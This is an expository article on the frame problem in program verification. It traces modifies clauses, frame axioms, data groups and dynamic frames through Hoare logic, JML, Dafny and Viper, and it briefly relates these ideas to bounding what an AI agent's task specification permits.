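# Modifies clauses, footprints and the frame rule: how programs bound their effects, and whether agent task specifications could

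## What is the frame problem in a program specification?

A program specification is a precise statement of what a piece of software has to do, and program verification is the practice of proving, usually with an automatic prover, that the software does it. The frame problem is the problem of stating briefly what an action leaves unchanged. It arises in verification because a description of what a procedure achieves doesn't restrict what else the procedure may do. For example, a procedure that sorts a list meets the description "the list is in order" even if it also deletes a file. Computer scientists have developed several ways to address this, including the modifies clause, which lists what a procedure may change, and the frame rule of separation logic, a logic for reasoning about memory piece by piece. The same problem arises when a person gives a task to an AI system that can edit files,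 alter databases and send messages.

*State* means everything whose value an action could change, including variables, memory, files, database rows and the record of messages sent. Almost any procedure leaves most of the state alone, and a proof about a larger program usually depends on that. Rivera and Meyer (2018) write in *AutoFrame* that it is fair to ask the person doing the proof what each operation changes, but a mechanical prover also needs a statement of what the operation does not change. Meyer (2015), in *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, had already counted the frame problem among the most vexing open problems of verification, particularly for object-oriented programs.

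### Hoare triples, agents and tools

The usual form of a specification comes from Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. It attaches two assertions to a program: a precondition, which concerns the state before the program starts, and a postcondition, which concerns the state after it finishes. The modern notation is {P} C {Q}, a Hoare triple, where P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. Its meaning is that if P is true before C starts, and C terminates, then Q is true at the end. (Hoare himself wrote P {Q} R, with the program in the middle.)

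His worked example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction and leaves a quotient q and a remainder r, all of them non-negative integers. In the modern notation the triple is

    {true} C {r < y and x = r + y × q}

where "true" means that there is no precondition. Hoare remarked that this is a necessary but not a sufficient condition for correctness. He went on to discuss termination, but there is another reason. Consider a program that sets x, q and r to 0 and y to 1. It divides nothing, and yet it satisfies the triple, since 0 < 1 and 0 = 0 + 1 × 0. Nothing in the postcondition ties the final values of x and y to the values they had at the start.

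The omission does little harm when the text of the program is available. Under Hoare's axiom of assignment, a fact holds after x := f if the same fact, with f in place of x, held before. A fact that does not mention x is therefore preserved, and {z = 7} x := x + 1 {z = 7} follows at once. (This assumes that z is not a second name for x; Hoare listed pointers among the features that present real difficulty.) Hoare also proposed that the assertions about a subroutine should serve as a lemma in the proof of any program that calls it, and that a programmer may always replace a subroutine with another that meets the same criterion. This allows a large program to be verified in pieces, but the caller's proof can then use only the lemma, not the subroutine's text. If the lemma does not mention z, a replacement that sets z to zero can satisfy it just as well as one that leaves z unchanged.

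The same structure recurs with AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to produce text, chooses one action after another in pursuit of a goal. It acts by calling tools, which are functions, commands or web services. A tool call is a request to use one of these, together with its arguments, and other software carries it out. The task specification is whatever a user or developer tells the agent, formally or in words, about the outcome they want and the limits on how to reach it. "Put Ada on the logic course" is a task specification, and it is also, more or less, a postcondition.

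### Enrolling a student

Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995), in *On the frame problem in procedure specifications*, work with just such a case, a procedure that enrols a student in a course. Pared down, and in a plainer notation than theirs, it needs only a few components of state. Let enrolled(s, c) be true when student s is on course c, let size(c) be the number of students on the course and limit(c) the number it can hold, and let a prime mark the value after the procedure has run. The precondition of Enrol(st, crs) is that the student is not yet on the course and that the course has room. The postcondition takes two lines:

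    enrolled′(st, crs)
    size′(crs) = size(crs) + 1

These two lines can be read loosely or tightly. On the loose reading, they are the procedure's whole obligation, and it may make any other change it likes. It could enrol the student, expel everyone from the chemistry course, and still be correct. On the tight reading, the lines carry an unstated condition that nothing else changes. Most people who write such a postcondition intend the tight reading, but the loose one is logically correct because a formula constrains only what appears in it.

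To get the tight reading in ordinary logic, the specifier has to write the rider out. Suppose that the system also records who teaches each course and what grade each student has. Then Enrol needs these additions:

    enrolled′(s, c) = enrolled(s, c)   for every pair (s, c) other than (st, crs)
    size′(c) = size(c)                 for every course c other than crs
    limit′(c) = limit(c)               for every course c
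    teacher′(c) = teacher(c)           for every course c
    grade′(s, c) = grade(s, c)         for every student s and course c

Formulas of this kind are frame axioms. Even the two components that Enrol changes need one each, because the procedure changes each component at a single point and must leave the rest of it unchanged. The specification has therefore grown from two lines to seven, and three of the new lines have nothing to do with enrolment.

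The number of frame axioms grows with the system. A specification with n procedures and m components of state needs m × n frame axioms, one for each pair of a procedure and a component. Each axiom covers either the whole component or the part that the procedure does not change. If there are 20 procedures and 30 components, and each procedure changes two components, the specifier wants to describe 40 effects but must also write 600 frame axioms. A specifier who later adds one component, say tuition fees, has to add a line to all 20 procedures.

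### Where the problem comes from

The frame problem arose in artificial intelligence before it appeared in software specification. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered it in 1969 while using logic to reason about actions. They used the situation calculus, in which each changeable fact carries an extra argument for the situation, or state of the world, in which it holds. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, retells their example, in which a person plans to telephone someone by looking up the number and dialing it. McCarthy and Hayes wrote plausible axioms for both steps but could not prove that the plan would work, because the axioms did not rule out that looking up the number makes the telephone disappear. They had to add conditions stating that the caller's possessions continue to exist and that the other person stays at home. They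 disliked having to add such conditions, and saw that n actions and m changeable properties, which they called fluents, might require mn of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a smaller example. Someone paints a red object blue in the house, then moves it to the garden. One axiom about painting and one about moving imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, since moving might have changed its colour. The entry says that M actions and N properties require "almost MN" frame axioms, because most actions do not affect most properties. *The Frame Problem Today*, a draft by McCarthy (1987), covers painting and moving in a world with several blocks. It needs all four frame axioms for the same reason as the Enrol example, since moving one block must not move the others.

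McCarthy proposed a default rule, the law of inertia, that everything stays the same unless there is reason to think otherwise (Hölldobler and Thielscher, 1995, *Computing change and specificity with equational logic programs*). Classical logic cannot express this rule, because adding an axiom never removes a conclusion, whereas a default must be withdrawn when an exception turns up. Other logics allow this, but they proved awkward to control. Schubert gives an example that matters for specifications, in which a dropped object breaks if it is fragile, but nobody knows whether it is. Under a method that minimises change, it follows that the object does not break, and therefore that it was not fragile, even though whoever wrote the axioms meant to leave the outcome open. Specifiers often leave outcomes open on purpose; Enrol, for example, might be free to put the student in any seminar group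 or in none.

### Two harder cases

Besides being long, frame axioms get complicated when a procedure's effects depend on a condition, a case Borgida and colleagues also consider. Suppose that Enrol no longer requires a free place, and instead puts the student on a waiting list when the course is full. The postcondition must now distinguish the two cases, and so must the frame axioms. If there is room, they require the waiting list to stay the same, and if there is none, they require the enrolments and the size to stay the same. If the specifier instead exempted all three components from the frame axioms because the procedure sometimes changes each of them, an implementation could enrol the student and scramble the waiting list as well. The specifier must in effect write a separate frame for every branch, and nested conditions make this worse.

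The other case is more damaging because the frame axioms make the specification impossible to satisfy. Suppose Drop(st, crs) takes a student off a course and has frame axioms like Enrol's. To describe a single transaction in which a student leaves logic and joins algebra, the specifier joins the two specifications with "and". Drop requires that the student is not on the logic course afterwards. Enrol's frame axiom, applied to algebra, requires that enrolment stays the same for every student-course pair except this student and algebra. Since the student was on the logic course before, they must still be on it, which contradicts Drop's requirement, so no program can meet the combined specification. The postconditions are consistent without the frame axioms. Running Drop first and Enrol second also avoids the contradiction, because each frame axiom then applies only to its own step. The contradiction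 arises because "nothing else changes" was true of each procedure alone, but the specifier wrote it as if it would still hold when the procedures were combined.

### Change axioms and the closed system

The remedy Borgida and colleagues adopt is to leave the postconditions loose and attach the limits to the components of state instead. For each component, a change axiom lists the procedures that could have altered it. For the original enrolment system (without the waiting list), the axioms would be roughly as follows.

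| If this differs before and after a call | then the call was |
|---|---|
| enrolled(s, c) | Enrol(s, c) or Drop(s, c) |
| size(c) | Enrol(s, c) or Drop(s, c), for some student s |
| teacher(c) | Assign(t, c), for some teacher t |

The idea has a history in artificial intelligence, where Schubert named it *explanation closure*, because each axiom supplies a complete set of explanations for a given kind of change. He credited the method to Andrew Haas, who had proposed it in 1987. Schubert's example is a robot that walks across a room with an object in its grip. If it had stopped holding the object, it must have put it down or dropped it; walking is neither; so it still holds the object. The proof for the enrolment system goes the same way. Suppose that the teacher of the logic course were different after Enrol(Ada, Logic). By the change axiom the call must have been an Assign. But Enrol and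 Assign are different procedures, and so the teacher is the same as before. (The proof does need the fact that the two names stand for different procedures, which is easy to overlook.)

The system with 20 procedures and 30 components now needs 30 change axioms, with about 40 mentions of procedures between them, instead of 600 frame axioms. Schubert argued that in general such axioms take up about as much room as the description of the effects, though he acknowledged that his argument was intuitive and empirical and depended on the form that natural descriptions of actions tend to take. The hard cases also become manageable. For the conditional version of Enrol, the change axiom for the waiting list names Enrol together with the condition that the course was full. For the combined transaction, the specifier joins the two loose postconditions, which do not conflict, and adds the new procedure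 to the lists for enrolled and size. An outcome that the specifier left open stays open, because a change axiom permits a change without requiring one.

The method depends on the lists being complete. The change axiom for size makes a claim about every procedure in the system, including those other people wrote, whereas a frame axiom for Enrol describes only Enrol. If a colleague adds a procedure that merges two half-empty courses, the change axiom for size becomes false even though no existing procedure has changed. Every proof that relied on it is then unsupported until someone finds and amends the axiom. The method therefore assumes a closed system, in which the specifier knows all the procedures. This is reasonable for a single program under one team's control, but much less so for a library whose author will never see the programs that use it, or for an agent to which an operator can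 connect a new tool at any time.

Schubert recognized the limit, and his subtitle restricts the method to worlds with fully specified actions. His opening example is a room in which a man, a robot and a cat are the only potential agents and their actions are all known. He could offer no uniform way of deciding, outside such a room, which agents are relevant and where the boundaries of a situation lie. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite* (Schubert, 1994) paired explanation closure with a further closure assumption, about actions. The same limit helps explain why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved" while Meyer considers it a vexing open problem. The encyclopedia's verdict concerns logical theories whose author writes down all the actions. Different people write the parts of an object-oriented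 program, and the verifier of one part cannot count on seeing the rest.

In the notes to his draft, McCarthy suggests a different approach. To show in few steps that a thousand actions have left some fact unchanged, he treats sets of fluents as objects in their own right. If each action in a sequence modifies only members of a set A, then the whole sequence modifies only members of A. If all thousand actions move blocks, one step is enough to show that no block has changed colour. Like a frame axiom, this kind of limit is attached to an action, but it lists only the few things that may change, and the rest is inferred to stay the same. How can a specifier bound what one procedure changes without listing everything that stays the same or knowing every other procedure in the system?

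## How does a modifies clause say that nothing else changes?

A modifies clause lists what the procedure may change, and one general rule covers the rest. To state the rule exactly, think of the state as a set of locations, each holding a value. A location is either a variable or one field of one particular object, where an object is a group of named fields in memory. Let L be the set of locations that the clause denotes, and let a prime again mark the value after the call. The clause then stands for this formula:

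    value′(p) = value(p)   for every location p that existed before the call and is not in L

This is a single frame axiom, because it ranges over all locations instead of naming each one. The system with 20 procedures and 30 components needs only 20 clauses, with about 40 entries in total. If the specifier adds tuition fees, which none of the existing procedures touch, the old clauses also rule out changes to the fees without being edited. If a colleague adds a procedure for merging two courses, which would make a change axiom false, the clauses of Enrol and Drop remain true.

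### Four notations

VDM, the Vienna Development Method, dates from the 1970s. Its operations carry an external clause that marks each state variable either rd, which lets the operation read it, or wr, which also lets the operation change it. Larch, a family of specification languages from the 1980s and 1990s, used the keyword modifies, and early Larch specifications had the fuller wording "modifies at most". JML, the Java Modeling Language, adds specifications to Java programs in the form of comments, while Dafny is a programming language with its own verifier. For a procedure that may change only y, the four clauses look like this:

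    VDM      ext wr y : int
    Larch    modifies y
    JML      assignable y;
    Dafny    modifies this`y

The backquote in Dafny selects one field of an object. Without it, the clause covers every field, which often permits too much. The Dafny reference manual describes an object with six fields and a method that changes one of them. If the method has the clause "modifies this", its specifier must add a postcondition that the other five fields are unchanged. With the backquote, the clause alone is enough. Dafny has no such form for a single array element, whereas a JML clause can list one element or a range.

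### Using the clause in a proof

A verifier uses the clause in two places: wherever a program calls the procedure, and in the procedure's own body. The course page LARA's *Frame Conditions (Modifies Clauses)*, from a verification group at EPFL in Lausanne, has a small example with three global variables, x, y and z. Slightly tidied, it is:

    procedure inc()
      requires y ≥ 0
      ensures  y = old(y) + 1
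    { y := y + 1 }

    procedure test()
    { y := 0;  x := 2;  inc();  assert x = 2 }

Here "requires" introduces the precondition and "ensures" the postcondition, old(y) is the value of y before the call, and "assert" marks a claim that the verifier must prove. The claim is obviously true. But when the verifier works on test, it replaces the call with inc's specification and ignores inc's code. Since the specification has no modifies clause yet, the call becomes:

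    y1 := y;  assert y ≥ 0;  havoc x, y, z;  assume y = y1 + 1

The havoc command sets a variable to an arbitrary value. In the lecture slides *Static Program Verification (ctd.)*, Donaldson explains that the command exists only for analysis and is never executed. In his example, after x is set to 5 and havoc is applied to x, neither x = 5 nor x ≠ 5 is guaranteed to hold. In effect, havoc discards everything the verifier had established about x. The verifier then assumes the postcondition, which restores some information about y but none about x.

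Adding "modifies y" to inc changes one thing in the translation, which is that havoc now applies to y alone. The verifier has to prove one of these two statements, depending on whether the clause is there:

    without the clause:   for all x′, y′ and z′, if y′ = 0 + 1 then x′ = 2
    with the clause:      for all y′, if y′ = 0 + 1 then 2 = 2

The first is false, for example when x′ is 17. The second is true, because x still has the value that test gave it.

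The tutorial for OpenJML, a verifier for Java programs with JML specifications, runs the same experiment on two counters. Both increment methods pass, but the tool cannot prove that the second counter is still 0 after a call that increments the first. Once each method has an assignable clause, the whole program passes. The tutorial also considers a postcondition that the second counter keeps its old value, which would work here but isn't practical in general, partly because a caller can see locations that the method cannot. A modifies clause protects those locations too, even if its author doesn't know they exist.

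The verifier can safely forget only y because it has also checked inc's body. The *Java Modeling Language (JML) Reference Manual* (Cok, Leavens and Ulbrich, 2026) gives two conditions for this check. The target of each assignment must lie in the set that the procedure's modifies clause denotes, and the set of each procedure it calls must be a subset of its own. The body of inc passes because it assigns only to y. A procedure called audit that has the clause "modifies z" and calls inc would fail because {y} is not a subset of {z}, even though audit's own text never assigns to y. Together, the conditions cover every way a body can change an existing location.

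Neither condition is hard to check in principle. Leino, who created Dafny, works through such a proof in *Specification and Verification of Object-Oriented Software*, lecture notes from about 2008, and remarks that the checking takes obsessive attention to detail rather than hard mathematics, so it suits an automatic prover. However, the verifier needs the procedure's body. If the procedure belongs to a library available only in compiled form, callers can still rely on its clause, but only as an unproved assumption.

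### Permission and defaults

A modifies clause permits changes without requiring them, so a body fails the check only if the clause is too narrow. If inc had the clause "modifies x, y", its body would still pass, although it never writes to x. But the proof of test would fail again, because it could no longer assume that the call leaves x unchanged. The specifier can recover that fact by adding the postcondition x = old(x).

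Procedures with conditional effects raise the same issue. A single clause for the version of Enrol with a waiting list must list everything that either branch changes, so it permits too much in both. JML lets the specifier divide a specification into cases, each with its own precondition and assignable clause. The method must obey every case whose precondition holds when the call begins. One case can cover a course with room and permit changes to the enrolments and the size, while another covers a full course and permits a change only to the waiting list.

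Leaving out the clause has opposite effects in JML and Dafny. JML defaults to "assignable \everything", so the body can write anywhere and the caller can't assume that any location is unchanged. Dafny defaults to the empty set, so the caller can assume that all existing objects are unchanged, and the body fails verification if it writes to one. A forgotten clause therefore tends to cause a failed proof in the caller's code under JML and in the procedure's own code under Dafny. Dafny has no wildcard for declaring that a method may modify everything.

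The languages also differ when a specification has two clauses. Dafny takes the union of the lists, while JML takes the intersection, so "assignable i" followed by "assignable j" permits no change. This follows from treating each clause as a complete statement that nothing else changes. The specifications of Drop and Enrol clashed for the same reason when the specifier joined them with "and".

### New objects and restored values

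The formula at the start covers only locations that existed before the call, so a procedure may create an object and fill in its fields without listing them. The caller cannot have known anything about those fields beforehand. In Leino's lecture notes, a method adds a value to the front of a linked list by creating a new node, storing the value there and pointing the node at the old list. Its modifies clause is empty because the nodes of the old list keep all their values. The method that initializes a node has the clause "modifies this" because, in his version of Dafny, the caller creates the node first and the method then writes to an existing object.

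Whether a procedure may change x and then restore it depends on how the clause is checked. Suppose a procedure with the clause "modifies y" sets x to 0, uses it in a calculation and then restores it to 2. The value of x is the same before and after the call, so the formula is true. A check of each write, however, rejects the procedure at its first assignment to x.

Specification languages differ on this. According to the Dafny manual, Dafny forbids the write even if it stores the value the location already holds. SPARK, a verifiable subset of Ada, also forbids it. ACSL, a specification language for C, uses the before-and-after comparison. JML defines its assignable clause in terms of writes, but KeY, a Java verifier, applies the comparison to the same clause. A program can therefore satisfy its clause in one tool and violate it in another.

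As the OpenJML tutorial points out, the write-by-write check doesn't depend on the values the program computes. It also keeps the rule for nested calls simple. Under a before-and-after comparison, a procedure may call another that changes x and then undo the change, so the subset test would reject some correct programs. A specifier can still satisfy the stricter write-by-write check by listing x and adding the postcondition x = old(x), which also tells the caller that x is unchanged.

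The difference matters most when a procedure doesn't finish. If a procedure overwrites x and then loops forever, there is no final state to compare with the initial one, so under the before-and-after definition it has modified nothing. Checking each write catches the change to x even though the procedure never finishes.

### When two names denote one location

An alias is a second name for the same piece of state, and it makes a modifies clause unreliable if a verifier treats the clause as a list of names. Suppose a procedure reset(a, b) takes two objects and has the clause "modifies a.val", and the caller knows that b.val is 7 before the call. A verifier that worked with names would discard any facts about a.val and keep b.val = 7. But if the caller passes the same object for both arguments, a.val and b.val are the same location, which reset may have set to 0.

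To avoid this, verifiers identify a location by its object and field, whatever name the program uses for the object. After the call, the verifier discards any earlier fact about the val field of the object that a refers to. It can keep b.val = 7 only if it can prove that a and b refer to different objects, perhaps because the caller has just created one of them.

Aliases cause trouble in the body as well. Take a procedure with three parameters, a, b and c, each of them a node in a linked list:

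    modifies a.next, b.next.val
    { a.next := c;  b.next.val := 0 }

The clause is wrong, even though it repeats the two assignment targets word for word. Suppose a and b are the same node, whose next field points to a node m before the call. The clause then permits changes to that node's next field and to m.val. The first assignment makes the next field point to c, so the second sets c.val to 0. If c is not m, the procedure writes to a location the clause doesn't permit.

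This result depends on evaluating the clause in the state before the call, as JML does, so that callers can work out the possible effects in advance. The rule affects even programs without aliased parameters. If a body adds 1 to n and then assigns to a[n], its clause must list a[n+1], because the clause uses the old value of n.

A verifier catches the faulty procedure when it cannot prove that the second write falls within the permitted set. The proof fails because a and b might be the same node. To correct the clause, the specifier can either list c.val as well or add the precondition a ≠ b, which every caller must then prove. A tool can also run the program, record the permitted locations when the procedure starts and compare each write with them. This requires no proof, but it finds the error only if some run passes the same node twice. Checks that look only at the text are less reliable.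 CHASE, an early static checker for JML's assignable clauses, could miss violations and also reject correct programs.

Another approach limits which aliases can exist. Müller, Poetzsch-Heffter and Leavens (2001), in *Modular Specification of Frame Properties in JML*, address aliases that give outside code access to an object's internal parts. If another part of the program holds a reference to a node inside a list, it can change the list's contents without calling any of the list's procedures. To prevent this, they give each group of internal objects an owner and allow outside references to the group only for reading.

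### When a subclass has more to write

In object-oriented languages, a programmer can define a subclass, a kind of object that has everything its parent class has and may add fields of its own. A subclass may also override a procedure, replacing the parent's version. Code written for the parent should work with objects of the subclass too, a property called substitution. A verifier relies on substitution because it often has to check code without knowing whether an object belongs to the parent class or to one of its subclasses.

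Suppose the class Counter has a field y and a procedure inc with the clause "modifies y". A subclass written later, LoggedCounter, adds a field called calls and overrides inc so that it also adds 1 to calls. Another procedure, tick(c), accepts any Counter, calls c.inc() and has the clause "modifies c.y". The verifier accepts the body of tick because it uses Counter's specification of inc. If a program passes tick a LoggedCounter whose calls field is 0, the clause implies that calls will still be 0 afterwards, but it will be 1.

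To prevent this, Dafny requires the modifies set of an overriding method to be a subset of the parent's. JML has a similar rule, under which an override inherits the parent's specification and must obey it as well as its own. Both rules make substitution sound, but they would reject LoggedCounter and many other subclasses. *Data groups* (Leino, 1998) identified this as a problem for specifications in general, since overriding methods often need to modify fields that their subclasses introduce.

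Each obvious way around the rule has a drawback. Counter's author cannot list the calls field, because it doesn't exist yet. If the clause permits changes to everything, callers can prove almost nothing. A compromise is to permit changes to every field of the object, including any that a subclass may add. The Dafny manual does this for a class of movable shapes that has no fields. Its Move method has the clause "modifies this", and its overrides can write to the two coordinates of a square or the four of a triangle. But callers of Move can then no longer rely on what they knew about any of the shape's fields, and the clause covers only that one object. If LoggedCounter kept its record in a separate log object, "modifies this" would not permit inc to write there. The parent's author needs a name for state that somebody else will define later, which Leino's data groups provide.

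## How can a specification name state that is hidden or not yet created?

A class usually hides its fields so that its author can change them later without breaking other people's code. A modifies clause is public, so listing the fields there would expose them to callers and undo this protection. Yet the clause must permit writes to them, or the procedure's own body would fail its check. It must also cover state that does not exist when the specifier writes the clause, such as the field that LoggedCounter adds to Counter, or the nodes that a linked list will allocate as it grows. The specifier therefore needs a public name for a changing collection of hidden locations, and the verifier needs a rule for working out which locations the name covers.

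### Model fields and data groups

A model field is a field that exists only in the specification and whose value depends on the real fields. *Dynamic Frames* (Kassios, 2006) uses the term "specification variable" and gives the example of a module for sets of integers. Callers see a model field S, which is the set, and a procedure insert with the clause "modifies S". The implementation keeps the elements in a private array L and defines S as the set of values that occur in L. The clause permits changes to S and everything S depends on, including L. If a programmer later replaces the array with a tree, the definition of S changes but the clause stays the same.

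Because a model field has a value, it can also limit changes to the fields it depends on. Suppose a private procedure's clause lists L but not S. Under the rule in Leino's earlier work, the procedure may reorder the array but may not add a new number, because that would change S. In his 1998 paper, Leino explains why he came to doubt this rule for one common case. He and his colleagues had been using a model field called state in many modifies clauses without ever defining its value, so the rule had no value to protect. A model field without a value is a data group, a named set of fields and other groups.

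A data group makes the counter example from the previous section legal:

    class Counter {
      group tally
      field y in tally
      procedure inc() modifies tally
    }
    class LoggedCounter extends Counter {
      field calls in tally
      procedure inc() { y := y + 1;  calls := calls + 1 }
    }

The override keeps its parent's modifies clause and may write to calls because the declaration of calls puts that field in the group. A verifier that has access to this declaration no longer assumes that inc leaves calls unchanged. If some members of a group are not visible, the verifier adds an invented variable, called the residue, to represent them. Without the residue, it would wrongly accept a procedure that has an empty modifies clause but calls one that modifies a group with no visible members.

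It matters that the field declares its membership, because letting each override list the extra fields it changes would let the verifier miss errors. Leino shows this with an arcade game. Every figure in the game has a procedure update, which calls updatePosition and updateColor. The hero's class overrides updatePosition so that it also changes the hero's velocity, and it declares this extra effect. Another procedure, which starts a new level, sets the velocity to 0 and calls update, and is specified to end with the velocity at 0. It doesn't meet this specification, since update calls the new updatePosition, which adds the hero's acceleration to the velocity. But the verifier accepts it, because the hero's class does not override update, so update's modifies clause still omits velocity. With data groups, velocity belongs to the group position, which belongs to the group that update may modify,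 so the verifier finds the error.

### When the hidden state is another object

So far each group has held fields of a single object. Many objects, however, keep part of their state in other objects; a stack, for example, may store its elements in a separate vector. Leino, Poetzsch-Heffter and Zhou (2002), in *Using Data Groups to Specify and Check Side Effects*, extend data groups to this case with declarations such as

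    field vec maps cnt into contents

Here vec is the stack's reference to its vector, cnt is the vector's count of elements, and contents is a data group of the stack. A procedure push(s, x) with the clause "modifies s.contents" may now change s.vec.cnt. A field like vec is called a pivot.

The extension is unsound without further restrictions. Suppose that code outside the stack's module has somehow obtained a reference v to the vector inside s:

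    n := v.cnt;  push(s, 3);  assert n = v.cnt

The declaration of vec is private, so a verifier checking this code has no information connecting v and s, and it accepts the assertion. When the program runs, push adds an element to that vector and the assertion fails. Kassios calls this abstract aliasing, because two names that look independent share hidden state. If the verifier rejected all such assertions, it could prove almost nothing about one object after a call that changes another.

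Leino and colleagues instead restrict what a program may do with a pivot. Under pivot uniqueness, a program may assign only null or a newly created object to vec, and it may not copy the value of vec into a variable or another field. It may still pass the value to a procedure, since push has to call the vector's own procedures, but the receiving procedure may not store it. This leaves one case uncovered, in which the three commands above are the body of a procedure that takes s and v as parameters, and the stack's own code calls it with s and s.vec. Owner exclusion rules this out by forbidding a program to pass s.vec to a procedure that has permission to modify s.contents.

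The two restrictions fix the problem, and Leino and colleagues thought they would not severely limit useful programs. But the restrictions forbid the usual way of inserting at the front of a linked list. For permission to modify the list to cover all its nodes, `head` and `next` must both be pivots. The insertion creates a node `n` and executes `n.next := head`, which copies the value of a pivot. Their automatic prover's heuristics could also send it into an endless loop on a procedure that adds 1 to every value in a list, even though the proof was short by hand.

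### Dynamic frames

Kassios removes the restrictions on programs and makes the specification language more expressive. Earlier methods ensure that two names never share state unless a declaration connects them. His method lets a specifier say, wherever it matters, that two names currently share no state. It does this with a dynamic frame, a model field whose value is a set of allocated locations. The set can change as the program runs.

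A frame f *frames* a value v if v depends on nothing outside f:

    for every later state:  if each location in f keeps its value, then v′ = v

Suppose that f frames x, that g frames y, and that f and g are disjoint. A procedure that changes only locations in f, or newly allocated ones, leaves y as it was. To use this argument again at the next call, the caller must know that the two frames are still disjoint. Kassios therefore adds the swinging pivots requirement, which says that a frame may grow only by locations that were unallocated before the call:

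    f′ ⊆ f ∪ Unused

If g also frames itself, meaning that the set g can change only if the value of one of its locations changes, then the new f and the new g are also disjoint. Whoever writes the procedure does not need to know that g exists.

Dafny has this method built in, with sets of objects in place of sets of locations. Each object stores its frame in a ghost field, a field that only the verifier uses. The *Draft Dafny Reference Manual* (2022) names the field Repr, for the object's representation. A list of numbers, simplified from the one in Leino's lecture notes, looks like this:

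    class List {
      var head: Node
      ghost var items: sequence of numbers
      ghost var Repr: set of objects

      function Valid()
        reads this, Repr

      method Insert(d)
        requires Valid()
        modifies Repr
        ensures  Valid() and fresh(Repr − old(Repr))
        ensures  items = [d] + old(items)
      {
        n := new Node
        n.data := d;  n.next := head
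        head := n
        items := [d] + items
        Repr := Repr ∪ {n}
      }
    }

Valid() is true if Repr contains the list object and all its nodes, and items matches the numbers stored in the nodes. fresh(X) means that every object in X was created during the call, so the first postcondition includes the swinging pivots requirement.

### One insertion, step by step

Suppose list a holds [4] in node p and list b holds [9] in node q. Then a.Repr is {a, p} and b.Repr is {b, q}, which are disjoint. The program calls a.Insert(7).

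The verifier checks the body once, for all lists. The new node n is in neither set, because a Dafny program can hold references only to objects that already exist. The body may fill in n's fields because n is new. The remaining three assignments write to fields of a, which the clause permits because Valid() implies that a is in a.Repr. At the end a.Repr is {a, p, n}, and the only object added is n, which is fresh.

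The caller's proof uses only the specification. Let N be the set of objects created during the call.

- Since b is valid, b is in b.Repr and therefore not in a.Repr. The call changes no field of b, and Repr is one of those fields, so b.Repr′ = b.Repr.
- By the postcondition, a.Repr′ ⊆ a.Repr ∪ N.
- Every object in b.Repr existed before the call, so b.Repr and N have nothing in common.

Together these give

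    a.Repr′ ∩ b.Repr′  ⊆  (a.Repr ∩ b.Repr) ∪ (N ∩ b.Repr)  =  ∅

The lists are still disjoint, and the same proof works for the next insertion into either one. They were disjoint initially because the program created b after a, and the method that initializes a list is also specified to add only fresh objects.

Suppose a method on a receives the node q as an argument, executes p.next := q and adds q to a.Repr. It writes only to p and a, so it satisfies "modifies Repr", and b still holds [9]. But the two sets now share q, so a later method that doubles every number in a would also change b. The fresh postcondition prevents this because q is not a new object.

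A method that needs to take over existing nodes can have a different postcondition. Kassios specifies a method called paste, which joins another list's nodes to the current list. The current list's frame may grow to include new locations and the other list's frame, so callers know they can no longer treat the two lists as independent. Pivot uniqueness would not allow such an exception.

Repr also covers a LoggedCounter that keeps its log in a separate object. If Counter's clause is "modifies Repr", the subclass can add the log to its Repr without changing the clause. The Dafny project's page *Proving termination by decreasing Repr* uses this method for a counter that works by calling another counter.

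### Why a function needs a reads clause

Before the program can insert into b, the verifier must prove that b.Valid() is still true. Valid is a pure function, so it computes a value from the state without changing it. But the call a.Insert(7) did change the state, and without a specification of which part of the state Valid depends on, the verifier cannot assume that b.Valid() returns the same value as before.

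Looking up the definition of Valid does not always help. The definition may be private, and in Leino's version it is recursive: a node is valid only if the next node is valid, and so on down a list of unknown length. The clause "reads this, Repr" provides what the verifier needs, and the verifier can use it as an axiom:

    if every field of every object in {b} ∪ b.Repr keeps its value,
    then b.Valid()′ = b.Valid()

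This is Kassios's definition of framing applied to a function. The insertion into a wrote only to objects in a.Repr and to new objects, and none of these is in b.Repr. So b.Valid() is still true, however Valid is defined. The axiom doesn't establish that a.Valid() still holds, since the call may have changed the objects it depends on, so Insert's postcondition has to include Valid() again.

The axiom is safe only if the reads clause lists everything the function reads, so Dafny checks that the function's body reads nothing else. The clause lists "this" separately because the body has to read this.Repr before it can establish that the object is in that set. A reads clause bounds what a function's value depends on, which is a different concern from keeping data confidential.

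### Annotation and automation

Explicit sets make specifications longer. In Leino's lecture notes, the method that adds an element to a queue has five statements that perform the operation and five that update ghost fields, two of which apply to every node. But the prover can then work with ordinary formulas about sets and never has to reason about which nodes the program can reach by following pointers. His verifier checked a linked-list class, including a method that reverses the list in place, in about 1.3 seconds on a 2008 desktop computer. Much of the extra text is the same in every class. The course slides *Software Specification* describe an experimental Dafny feature, autocontracts, that generates most of it once the programmer has marked the class and declared Valid(). Dafny's *Verification of Object-Oriented Programs* also uses the sets to show that a recursive Length function terminates,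 since a list cannot loop back on itself if no node is in the Repr of its successor.

Region logic keeps the explicit sets, called regions, and builds a Hoare logic around them. An effect can name one field of every object in a region, for example the next field of all nodes in r, whereas "modifies Repr" covers every field. The logic separates read, write and allocation effects. Under its frame rule, a formula that holds before a command still holds afterwards if the command writes none of the locations the formula reads. The formulas remain first-order, meaning they quantify over individual objects and values, which suits automatic provers. Writing a specification takes about as much work as in Dafny, because somebody still has to write the assignments that keep each region up to date.

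Implicit dynamic frames do away with the sets. They are the basis of Viper, a set of verification tools developed at ETH Zurich. An assertion acc(x.f) stands for permission to use field f of object x, and a procedure may use only the fields for which its precondition supplies permission or which belong to objects it creates. The verifier therefore works out the footprint from the precondition. If list(a) is a predicate that bundles the permissions for a and all its nodes, the framing part of Insert shrinks to

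    requires list(a)
    ensures  list(a)

A caller that holds both list(a) and list(b) gives up list(a) during the call and keeps list(b). Facts established about b before the call still hold afterward because no other procedure can write to that list in the meantime. There is no modifies clause, and the swinging pivots requirement holds automatically, since a procedure can return only permissions that it received or that came with new objects.

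Because list is recursive, the specifier still usually has to mark where the proof should open the predicate to reach the first node and where it should close it again. The prover must also account for permissions at every step. For lists and trees, this approach tends to take less text than maintaining Repr. But when several routes lead to the same node, as in a graph, a recursive predicate fits badly and an explicit set is often simpler.

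### Keeping the name up to date

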